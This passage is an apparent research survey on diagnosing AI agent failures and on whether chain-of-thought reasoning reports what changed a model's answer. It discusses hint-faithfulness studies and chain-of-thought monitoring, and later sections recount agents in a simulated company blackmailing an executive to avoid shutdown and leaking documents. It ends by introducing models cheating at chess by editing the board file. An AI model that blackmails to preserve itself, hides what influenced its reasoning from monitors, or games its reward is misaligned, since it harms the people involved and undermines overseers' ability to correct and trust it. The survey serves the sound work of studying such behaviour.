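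That second situation is common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed runs from τ-bench's airline and retail tasks to find the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of the failures had such a change, so we can't assume that a failed run has a decisive step. The share was nearly 40% for airline tasks and about 2% for retail. In most of the other runs, the agent had given up and handed the customer over. The agents were weak, with 64 successes in 660 runs, and a stronger agent might give up less often and do more damage.

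### How well models find it

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were initially unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun anything, so each label is an expert's judgement of what a correction would have done.

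Language models did badly at reproducing these labels. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best scores were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Scores have since risen a good deal. In the table below, the longer and harder runs come from a single hand-designed team of agents, and the other runs come from teams assembled by an algorithm.

| Method | Correct step, algorithm-built teams | Correct step, hand-built team |
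|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Model sees the whole transcript at once (2025) | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Tracing how errors spread, with GPT-4o (2026) | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, directly prompted (2026) | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, directly prompted (2026) | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The error-tracing method comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, traces the final error backwards, and picks up to four candidate steps. A model then predicts whether fixing each candidate would have made the run succeed, again without a rerun.

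The figures for directly prompted models come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28, which suggests that the tests used only part of the benchmark and that the two models differ by a single run on the hand-built team. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of much smaller models. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-built runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They conclude that the models' activations contain information about failures that is missing from their answers. But the probe learned from labelled examples, so it may partly have learned what labelled steps tend to look like.

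In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model for this task. On another benchmark, TracerTraj, it found the right step in 63.3% of runs, compared with 52.7% for the next best method.

Failures are hard to locate partly because the transcripts leave out information. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full input it was responding to, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of its failures impossible to locate reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs. Their best method for reading transcripts identified the right step in about 30% of these failures, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun parts of the run raised its accuracy to 33.3%.

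### High scores without a diagnosis

In Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that always names the last step, without looking at the run, agrees with the label 67% to 96% of the time. This is because when an agent gives up, no step made failure unavoidable, so by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On the failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that ignores the run, instead of the method's raw accuracy.

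Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, avoids doubtful labels by using deliberately created failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error at a known step of a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed.

But inserting an error can leave traces that reveal which step is faulty. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of these runs from an agent that plays a text game. A simple classifier that saw each step in isolation picked the faulty one every time. It could not have diagnosed the errors, because that requires information from other steps. For example, to recognise that the agent was wrong to declare a book ready to put away, the classifier would need to know that the agent never found the book. In this set, the agent's reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error, so choosing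 the last step with written reasoning was correct in 310 of 311 runs.

Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels reached 99.7% or more, 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. On a different benchmark, they compared inserted errors with natural failures. A word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors, 65.7% to 48.1%, but GPT-4.1 led 54.5% to 20.0% on the natural failures. So language models seem to diagnose some real failures, and a benchmark made mostly of inserted errors can hide this.

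### Correcting a step and running the agent again

Both definitions describe what would have happened if something had been different, and the direct way to find out is to go back, make the change and rerun the agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should rest on such a test or on a method validated by such tests. A person or model reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely occurred alongside it.

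Restarting the whole task is a poor way to test a correction. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that it uses a lot of resources and that the new run may diverge for unrelated reasons. The usual solution is to keep everything before the chosen step, change that step, and continue from there. But we can't simply replay the later actions. Suppose we correct the date at step 2 of the invented run. If the log records step 3 as "select flight 2", replaying that action now picks the second flight from a different list. The agent therefore has to choose the later actions again, and its new choices depend partly on chance.

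*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with chance by comparing distributions. It redraws one step many times and measures how the spread of outcomes shifts, although its validation so far covers only synthetic cases. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran a larger test. Small models worked in a simulated shop's back office, handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen frontier models then examined 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each. Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the chosen step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue five times. They scored the proposal as:

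$$\text{repair}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

Y is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, a′ is the replacement action, and a_t is the agent's original action. The second term is a placebo that removes the successes the agent would have had anyway on a second try. This matters because when Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of continuations still succeeded.

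Grok 4.7 had the best score, 51.3 percentage points, but none of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable. No model succeeded on five of the failures. Making one model always choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the shortcut that works well on labels doesn't work here. Ranking the models by how often they agreed with each other about the step would have given quite a different order.

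In one of the runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing required information. The models disagreed about where to step in:

| Proposed correction | Models | Successes after correction | Successes with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up an order | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
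| Step 42: change a refund amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last proposal made things worse. The other two helped, which brings back the problem of definition. Step 43 is the better place to repair the run, but the counterfactual definition selects the earliest step whose correction works, which would be step 34 if three successes in five count as working. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that they measure whether an intervention works, which may not identify the original cause.

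A model that diagnoses failures well afterwards may not supervise well during a run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it examined finished failures. It scored 30.6 when it watched the same runs as they happened, without knowing that they would fail, and could replace one action.

### Restoring the same situation

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the situation the agent was in. Canale and Soulis could check this exactly because their shop is deterministic, and they confirmed that every replayed observation matched the original. Most software doesn't allow such an exact check. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed sequence of actions. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the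 time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's stream of random numbers, so different tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem. The final outcomes didn't reveal it either, because the fixed sequence retried failed calls and reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change what a language model does.

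They also warn against correcting the transcript without undoing what the agent did. If an agent has cancelled the wrong booking, we could edit its history to show the right cancellation and let it continue, but the database would still contain the wrong one. This test measures how the agent responds to the edited history. To measure the mistake's full effect, we have to rerun the agent from before the cancellation.

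### When option 2 means something else

Averaging over many continuations tells a developer how likely the correction was to help. It doesn't answer the question about this particular run: what would the agent have done, given how it actually behaved that day? Some methods try to answer it by holding the agent's luck fixed. A language model's random choice of a token can be written as

$$\text{token}=\arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v+U_v)$$

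where λ_v is the model's score for token v and U_v is a random number. The observed choice tells us something about the random numbers, and we can reuse those numbers in the altered situation.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, show how this goes wrong. In a text adventure, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. What would it have done if it had met a lion instead? In the lion scene, option 2 happens to mean facing the animal. With invented scores and random numbers:

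| Option | Random number | Bear scene | Lion scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Face it: 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | Stay safe: 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Hide: 1.0 + 1.5 = **2.5** | Face it: 0.3 + 1.5 = **1.8** |
| 3 | 0.3 | Run away: 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Stay safe: 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |

The method predicts that an agent cautious enough to hide from a bear would have faced a lion, even though its own model scores that option lowest. This happens because the method carries over a preference for the symbol "2". An airline agent that selects flights by list position would have the same problem whenever a correction changes the list.

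The proposed solution describes the action by its meaning before carrying anything over, in this example by whether the agent acts cautiously or boldly. Because the agent hid from the bear, the method raises the probability of cautious actions in the lion scene, whatever numbers those actions have. It needs only samples of the model's output, and in tests on text games and written biographies it kept the meaning of actions more consistent than the token-level method did.

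Somebody still has to choose the description. An agent that selected the second flight in a list may have been selecting the cheapest fare, the earliest departure or a direct route. If these are three different flights in the list for the corrected date, each description predicts a different booking. The failed run alone may not show which description is right.

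## Hints in exam questions: whether written reasoning reports what changed the answer

An airline agent that picks the second flight in a list may first write that this flight has the cheapest fare. If that is why it picked the flight, we don't need to guess whether it chose by price or by position. Many agents write a chain of thought before they act, and this text is a natural candidate to replace feature attribution. It gives reasons in words, can connect several considerations in one argument, and takes no extra runs to read. But it is output from the same network, and a model that has learned to write convincing reasons hasn't necessarily learned to report what produced its answer. Researchers have tested this mostly on exam questions, where they can add a hint that may change the answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

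### How the test works

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say B.
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to B.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

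The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass step 4. Five of the six hints are text. One says that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and another says that the model chose B in an earlier conversation. A third lists B as the answer key in the question's metadata, a fourth says that the automatic grader expects B, and a fifth says that B comes from unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth hint adds no text and moves the wrong option to the top of the list. About three in ten hinted runs switched to the target, which left 10,276 cases for the five text hints.

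Steps 1 to 3 are a simple form of feature attribution. They compare the output with and without one part of the input, and the test then checks the written reasoning against the result. The chain of thought can't fully replace attribution here, because the test relies on attribution to establish what changed the answer. The test also covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant, so a model could pass by mentioning the professor even if it invented all its other reasons.

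Even the hint's effect on the answer is slightly uncertain. A model that answers C without a hint and B with one might have switched to B on a second attempt anyway, in which case its reasoning is right to leave the hint out. Young used settings that make a model's output nearly repeatable, but ran each question without a hint only once.

### Rates by model and by hint

This work starts from a 2025 study by Anthropic, whose six types of hint Young adapted. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the omission. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, they still mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

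Acknowledgement rates for Young's 12 models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained little of this, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Anthropic reported for it. The higher score doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit and the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The model may also have changed since Anthropic tested it.

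In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and found that the choice of classifier can matter a great deal. One classifier searches the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and counts any match as faithful. It sends the remaining cases to three language models, which vote on whether the answer depends on the hint. The other uses a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the answer depends on the hint in every case.

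| Hint | Cases | Faithful, by phrases then vote | Faithful, by single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the professor hint, 883 cases counted as faithful only under the first classifier, and two only under the second. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The first classifier counts this as faithful because the text mentions the professor, but the second does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental.

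Both readings are defensible. The text does warn readers that an outside suggestion was present, but it gives a misleading account of what decided the answer, since the model chose something else without the professor's suggestion. The choice of reading also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the first classifier and seventh under the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels to settle which reading was right, so a faithfulness rate means little without the exact rule used to calculate it.

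### What reaches the final answer

All these rates concern the reasoning, which users often don't see. In *Lie to Me*, a simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, broke this down for 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer:

| | Keyword in final answer | No keyword in final answer |
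|---|---|---|
| Keyword in reasoning | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| No keyword in reasoning | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B used hint keywords in 93.0% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. Keywords appeared in both the reasoning and the answer most often with the professor hint, in 58.8% of cases.

The direction of this gap is clear, but its size is less certain. The keyword lists include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are much more likely to appear in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer. A short answer may also omit the hint just because it is short.

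Asking the model for its reasons afterwards can work even less well. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that ruled out an item it almost always included. When the sentence gave an absurd reason (Einstein is human, and the model hates humans), the share of DeepSeek-R1's lists that contained the expected item fell from 99.7% to 26.4%. When they asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason between 1.0% and 17.9% of the time. One answer was instead that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

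When the inserted reasons were more plausible, the models gave the real reason in 14.2% to 70.9% of cases. These results show that text in the reasoning can change the answer, and that a later explanation can leave that text out. They may not show how well models explain their own reasoning, since the researchers wrote the inserted sentences.

### Incomplete or false

The hint test gives the same score to an incomplete explanation and a false one. Suppose a model reads that a professor favours B, looks for arguments for B, and is swayed by the two it finds. If its chain of thought gives those arguments but doesn't mention the professor, the explanation is incomplete, but the arguments did help to produce the answer. If instead the professor's opinion alone settled the answer, and the model would have chosen B whatever arguments it wrote down, the same text is false as an explanation.

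Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, base their reply to the hint studies on this distinction. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal operations, so any written account of it has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where the answer switched, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. They then tested what role the reasoning played in those cases.

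One test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. Another test adjusted a model's weights to make it forget a single reasoning step. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains of thought that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model was made to forget it. Both tests show that the reasoning, or the knowledge in it, affects the answer. But a misleading argument can also affect an answer, so passing these tests doesn't make the text a good account of why the model chose B.

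They also sampled up to 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and the average is over questions. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning often involves the hint without stating it.

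This is the weakest part of their case. The chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint can never fall as k grows, whatever the model is doing. If 13 of 100 samples mention the hint, the measure is 0.13 for one sample and about 0.91 for 16. They reply that the curves for the metadata hint and for a hint based on visual markers stayed nearly flat in the small models, which suggests that something about those hints stops the models from mentioning them. But a flat curve may only mean that mentions are very rare. The measure also covers many samples, while an agent's action comes from a single run with one chain of thought.

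Their best evidence comes from taking reasoning that was written under a hint but didn't mention it, and moving it into a prompt without the hint. For the professor hint, this reasoning detectably changed the probability of the hinted answer for every small model and task, so it mediated part of the hint's effect without mentioning the hint. When the metadata gave the answer outright, most of the effect generally bypassed the reasoning, while more of it went through the reasoning when the hint was a pattern of visual markers. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, reasoning written under the metadata hint lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

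Zaman and Srivastava report a serious weakness in their measurements. Only 36% of the chains of thought that their automatic judge marked as mentioning the hint did mention it, and the judge identified only 31% of all the chains that did. They repeated the first two tests on cases where no word of the hint appeared in the reasoning, and the conclusions held.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a model may need its reasoning to reach an answer even though the text omits information from the prompt that mattered. So the hint studies don't show that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but the reply doesn't show that the reasoning lists the main causes either. A lender's notice with four reasons is also incomplete, but the law requires those four to be the principal ones, whereas the reasoning in the hint experiments leaves out the hint that changed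 the answer.

### When the task requires written reasoning

A model can copy an answer from a professor without writing anything down, but it may need to write out its reasoning when using a hint takes several steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely, and kept problems that the model got wrong ten times out of ten. It then added hints ranging from the plain answer to sums and puzzles hidden in emails or code. A correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the hint.

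METR judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue. The relaxed one also accepts reasoning that shows every major step from the clue to the answer. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that in a dream it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This fails the strict standard because the model gives a false source for the calculation, but it passes the relaxed one because the model shows the steps it actually used.

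Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not work out without writing, METR found three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. By the strict standard, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. Difficult clues therefore seem to force models to write out their working, but not where it came from.

For many purposes the written reasoning is enough. METR gave a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and did almost as well on trivial clues. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without one, which could be a problem if clue use is rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, 10,000 runs would produce about ten correct alarms and 380 false ones.

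These results depend partly on an artificial prompt. Models often ignored the clues, so METR used wording that pushed them to use clues reliably. This wording may also have made them mention the clues more. METR also tried prompting models to hide their reasoning, and the results held up against modest attempts.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 newer models from six families on difficult science questions. With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it would have picked the hinted option by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hints that needed calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that did follow the hint generally wrote out the calculation. We would expect this pattern if METR's argument is right, although some models may have ignored the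 harder hints because they couldn't decode them or didn't try to.

How much writing a task requires also depends on the model. Most of the 11 models needed written reasoning to multiply numbers of several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may no longer need to show their working on tasks that once required it. Dhoot and Hao found it somewhat reassuring that even when models could decode a hint without written reasoning, they left it unmentioned in less than 30% of the cases where they followed it. But nothing in the task required models to mention the hint, so training could make them stop.

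### From exam questions to agents with tools

The refund agent's equivalent of a hint was a stored memory, not a sentence in the customer's message, and this difference may matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) put the same information about a user either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. For example, a model was asked about a county vote on resettling refugees, and the added information showed whether the user was liberal or conservative. The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's preference.

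They then took the answers that matched the preference and measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it, a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference. In all 15 open-weight models, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. The reasoning also recorded it less often for raw material than for summaries. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models, sometimes only because they disclosed the decision less often for user messages. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

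Some of the matching answers may be coincidences. Each preference was one of two opposite sides, so an answer could match it without being influenced by it, and reasoning that reported no influence would then be accurate. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by excluding questions on which the model already took a firm position without the added information. If tool results influence models less, coincidences would make up more of the matches and explain part of the gap.

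The tool call in these tests was also artificial, because the researchers wrote it and the model only continued from the result. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines the decision to call a tool. It uses probes to read that decision from a model's activations before the reasoning begins. This suggests that the reasoning may sometimes justify a choice the model has already made. The paper also alters this early signal and examines how the reasoning changes.

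The faithfulness rates from Anthropic and Young, and the evidence that unmentioned hints act through reasoning, come from multiple-choice questions. METR's results come from single maths problems. None of these experiments tracks a planted hint through a long run, where an agent's reasoning becomes part of its later input. Suppose a memory entry leads an agent to plan a refund at step 3, and the plan doesn't mention the entry. At step 10, the agent may write that it is issuing the refund because this was the plan. That statement would be accurate, so a test that checked only step 10 against the plan would miss the omission. To find it, researchers would have to rerun the agent without the memory entry and compare the reasoning at every later step.

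## Blackmail in a simulated company: testing a stated motive by resampling

Rerunning an agent can also test a reason that the agent did write down. In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which AI agents blackmailed an executive who was about to shut them down, and the agents often wrote that they were protecting themselves. If writing this helped cause the blackmail, agents that don't write it should blackmail less. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning just before such sentences and let the models continue many times. The sentences made almost no difference to how often the models blackmailed.

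### The scenario

The agent, Alex, handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the inbox that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system, and that he is having an affair. In the version that Macar and colleagues used, the time is 4:53 p.m., the chief executive is unreachable, and only Johnson can stop the wipe.

Anthropic tested 16 models. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions, including one not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced the rate from 96% to 37%.

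Alex faces both a threat of replacement and a conflict between its own goal and the company's new direction, so the researchers also tested each without the other. In one variation, Alex learned that a newer model with the same goals would replace it. Models still blackmailed Johnson. Some wrote that "self-preservation is critical", while others distrusted the replacement. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* reports that many models blackmailed him even when researchers gave them no goal. The researchers tested goal conflict alone in a different scenario, set at a military contractor, where all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time without any threat to themselves.

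The system prompt may explain why a threat alone was enough, which otherwise looks like evidence of a survival drive. The prompt told Alex to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, so a model might write about its survival because it had more or less been instructed to. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on this one line.

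### Cutting the reasoning at a sentence

Macar and colleagues used four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. They collected 20 chains of thought per model, all ending in blackmail. For each sentence, they kept everything before it and had the model write the rest 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the final responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, forming a plan or expressing self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

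Many reruns begin with a sentence that means the same as the original. The measure of importance therefore uses only those that begin with something different:

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

S_i is the original sentence and T_i is the one the model writes in its place. They count as different if a standard measure of similarity in meaning falls below its median. p(A) is the distribution of responses with the original sentence in place, and p(A′ | …) is the distribution without it. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

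$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose there are only two outcomes, blackmail and no blackmail. If the blackmail rate is 60% with the sentence and 40% without it, the divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4), or 0.081. Some other changes, for comparison:

| Blackmail rate with the sentence | Rate without it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 0.002 |
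| 60% | 40% | 0.081 |
| 60% | 10% | 0.551 |

For small changes, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) uses a simpler, signed measure, the change in the expected outcome due to a reasoning step. In the third row, that would be +20 percentage points.

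A sentence can predict the outcome almost perfectly and still have little effect on it. In another experiment by Macar and colleagues, a model decided whether to interview job applicants. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was no 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### When the idea comes back

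Models often return to an idea after researchers remove it, so removing a sentence can understate the idea's effect. Suppose Alex writes that it could threaten to reveal the affair, and 90% of runs containing this sentence end in blackmail. We remove the sentence and rerun the model 100 times. In 80 of the reruns, the model mentions the threat again a few lines later, and 72 of those end in blackmail. In the other 20, the idea never returns, and only two end in blackmail. The blackmail rate falls from 90% to 74% across all the reruns, but to 10% in those where the idea never returns. Leave-one-out attribution has the same weakness when a fact appears twice in an agent's history.

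Macar and colleagues therefore measured a sentence's resilience, the number of times they had to intervene before its content stayed away:

1. Rerun the model from the sentence onward.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, move to that sentence and rerun from there.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears, and count the rounds.

Their stricter measure of importance, which they call counterfactual++, uses only reruns in which the idea never comes back:

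$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

In the example, the simple measure gives 0.10 and the strict one gives 1.76.

### What happened to the survival sentences

Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their strict importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points for a blackmail rate near 60%. With 100 reruns on each side, chance alone would typically produce a divergence of 0.01 or more when the outcome is uncertain, so we couldn't distinguish such a small value from zero for any single sentence.

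Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Johnson and make clear that the affair would come out, had higher strict importance. The simple measure had scored all sentence types roughly equally. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision seems to come from recognising leverage and making a plan, and that the statements about survival are more like rationalisations.

The negative result is more convincing than the positive one. Agents nearly always write a plan to blackmail someone before doing it, so keeping only the runs without such a plan automatically removes most of the blackmail. This must explain some of the importance of plan sentences. The same filtering would also have inflated the score for survival sentences if they tended to accompany blackmail, but that score stayed near zero. The labelling rules also favoured finding an effect for survival sentences, because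 they counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

There may be a ceiling effect, though. All 80 chains of thought ended in blackmail, and nearly every rerun from some points in them may have too, which would leave little room for any sentence to matter.

The method also takes a lot of computation. A chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 reruns, and the strict measure then discards many of them. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that resampling doesn't show how one sentence influences another, because it scores each sentence only by the final result.

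### Inserted sentences and resampled ones

A test that takes less compute is to write a sentence by hand, insert it into the reasoning and see what changes. Macar and colleagues tried this with sentences that might deter blackmail, such as doubts or ethical considerations, including some from other models and some from the same model's reasoning in other runs. They compared these with resampled sentences. To get those, they let the model continue from the chosen point and kept a continuation that expressed the intended meaning.

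The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the final blackmail rate. The resampled ones had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail completely. The immediate effects on the reasoning differed less:

| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
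| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

In one run, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a remark about Johnson's passcode, and the model simply went on discussing the keycard. In another, after the model speculated that Johnson's lover might have the passcode, resampling produced "However, that's speculative". This sentence fitted the context, and the model moved on to a plan to email the board.

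So when a handwritten sentence has no effect, the idea in it may still matter. Handwritten sentences don't always have weaker effects than resampled ones, though. On maths problems, they had no immediate effect 9.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences, and the inserted remark about Einstein in an earlier experiment changed DeepSeek-R1's lists dramatically. Survival sentences had near-zero effects on blackmail whether the researchers inserted or resampled them, which provides a second check on the main result.

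### A hint that acts through many sentences

Macar and colleagues also used resampling on the standard hint test, in which the prompt includes a professor's supposed answer and the model adopts it without mentioning the professor. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made a model at least ten percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. This resembles activation patching, but it moves text between runs instead of activations.

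The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as more sentences were copied. Some rise is inevitable, because any reasoning that concludes with B will lead the model to answer B once enough of it is in place. The gradual shape is more informative, because the rise would have come at the end if the model had reasoned normally and then switched to B. The model also wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

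Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". On their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the model does reach its answer through the resulting argument. The influence is hard to detect by reading the argument because it may contain no false sentences.

The job-applicant experiment also suggests that a factor the model doesn't mention can act largely through sentences about something else, such as whether a candidate is too senior. Qwen3-8B read the same CV under names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention this kind of influence in their reasoning. But in a statistical analysis comparing Black women with White men, differences in the other sentences the model wrote accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect. This mediation was significant for five of the eight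 CVs.

### Cheating at games when the reasoning is hidden

Companies that sell access to closed models usually show only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders can't stop the reasoning at a chosen sentence and resample from there. In a two-week study of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gerson and Aditya resampled whole actions instead. The models played chess and a large version of noughts and crosses against a strong program, and could cheat by, for example, editing the file that stored the board. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend.

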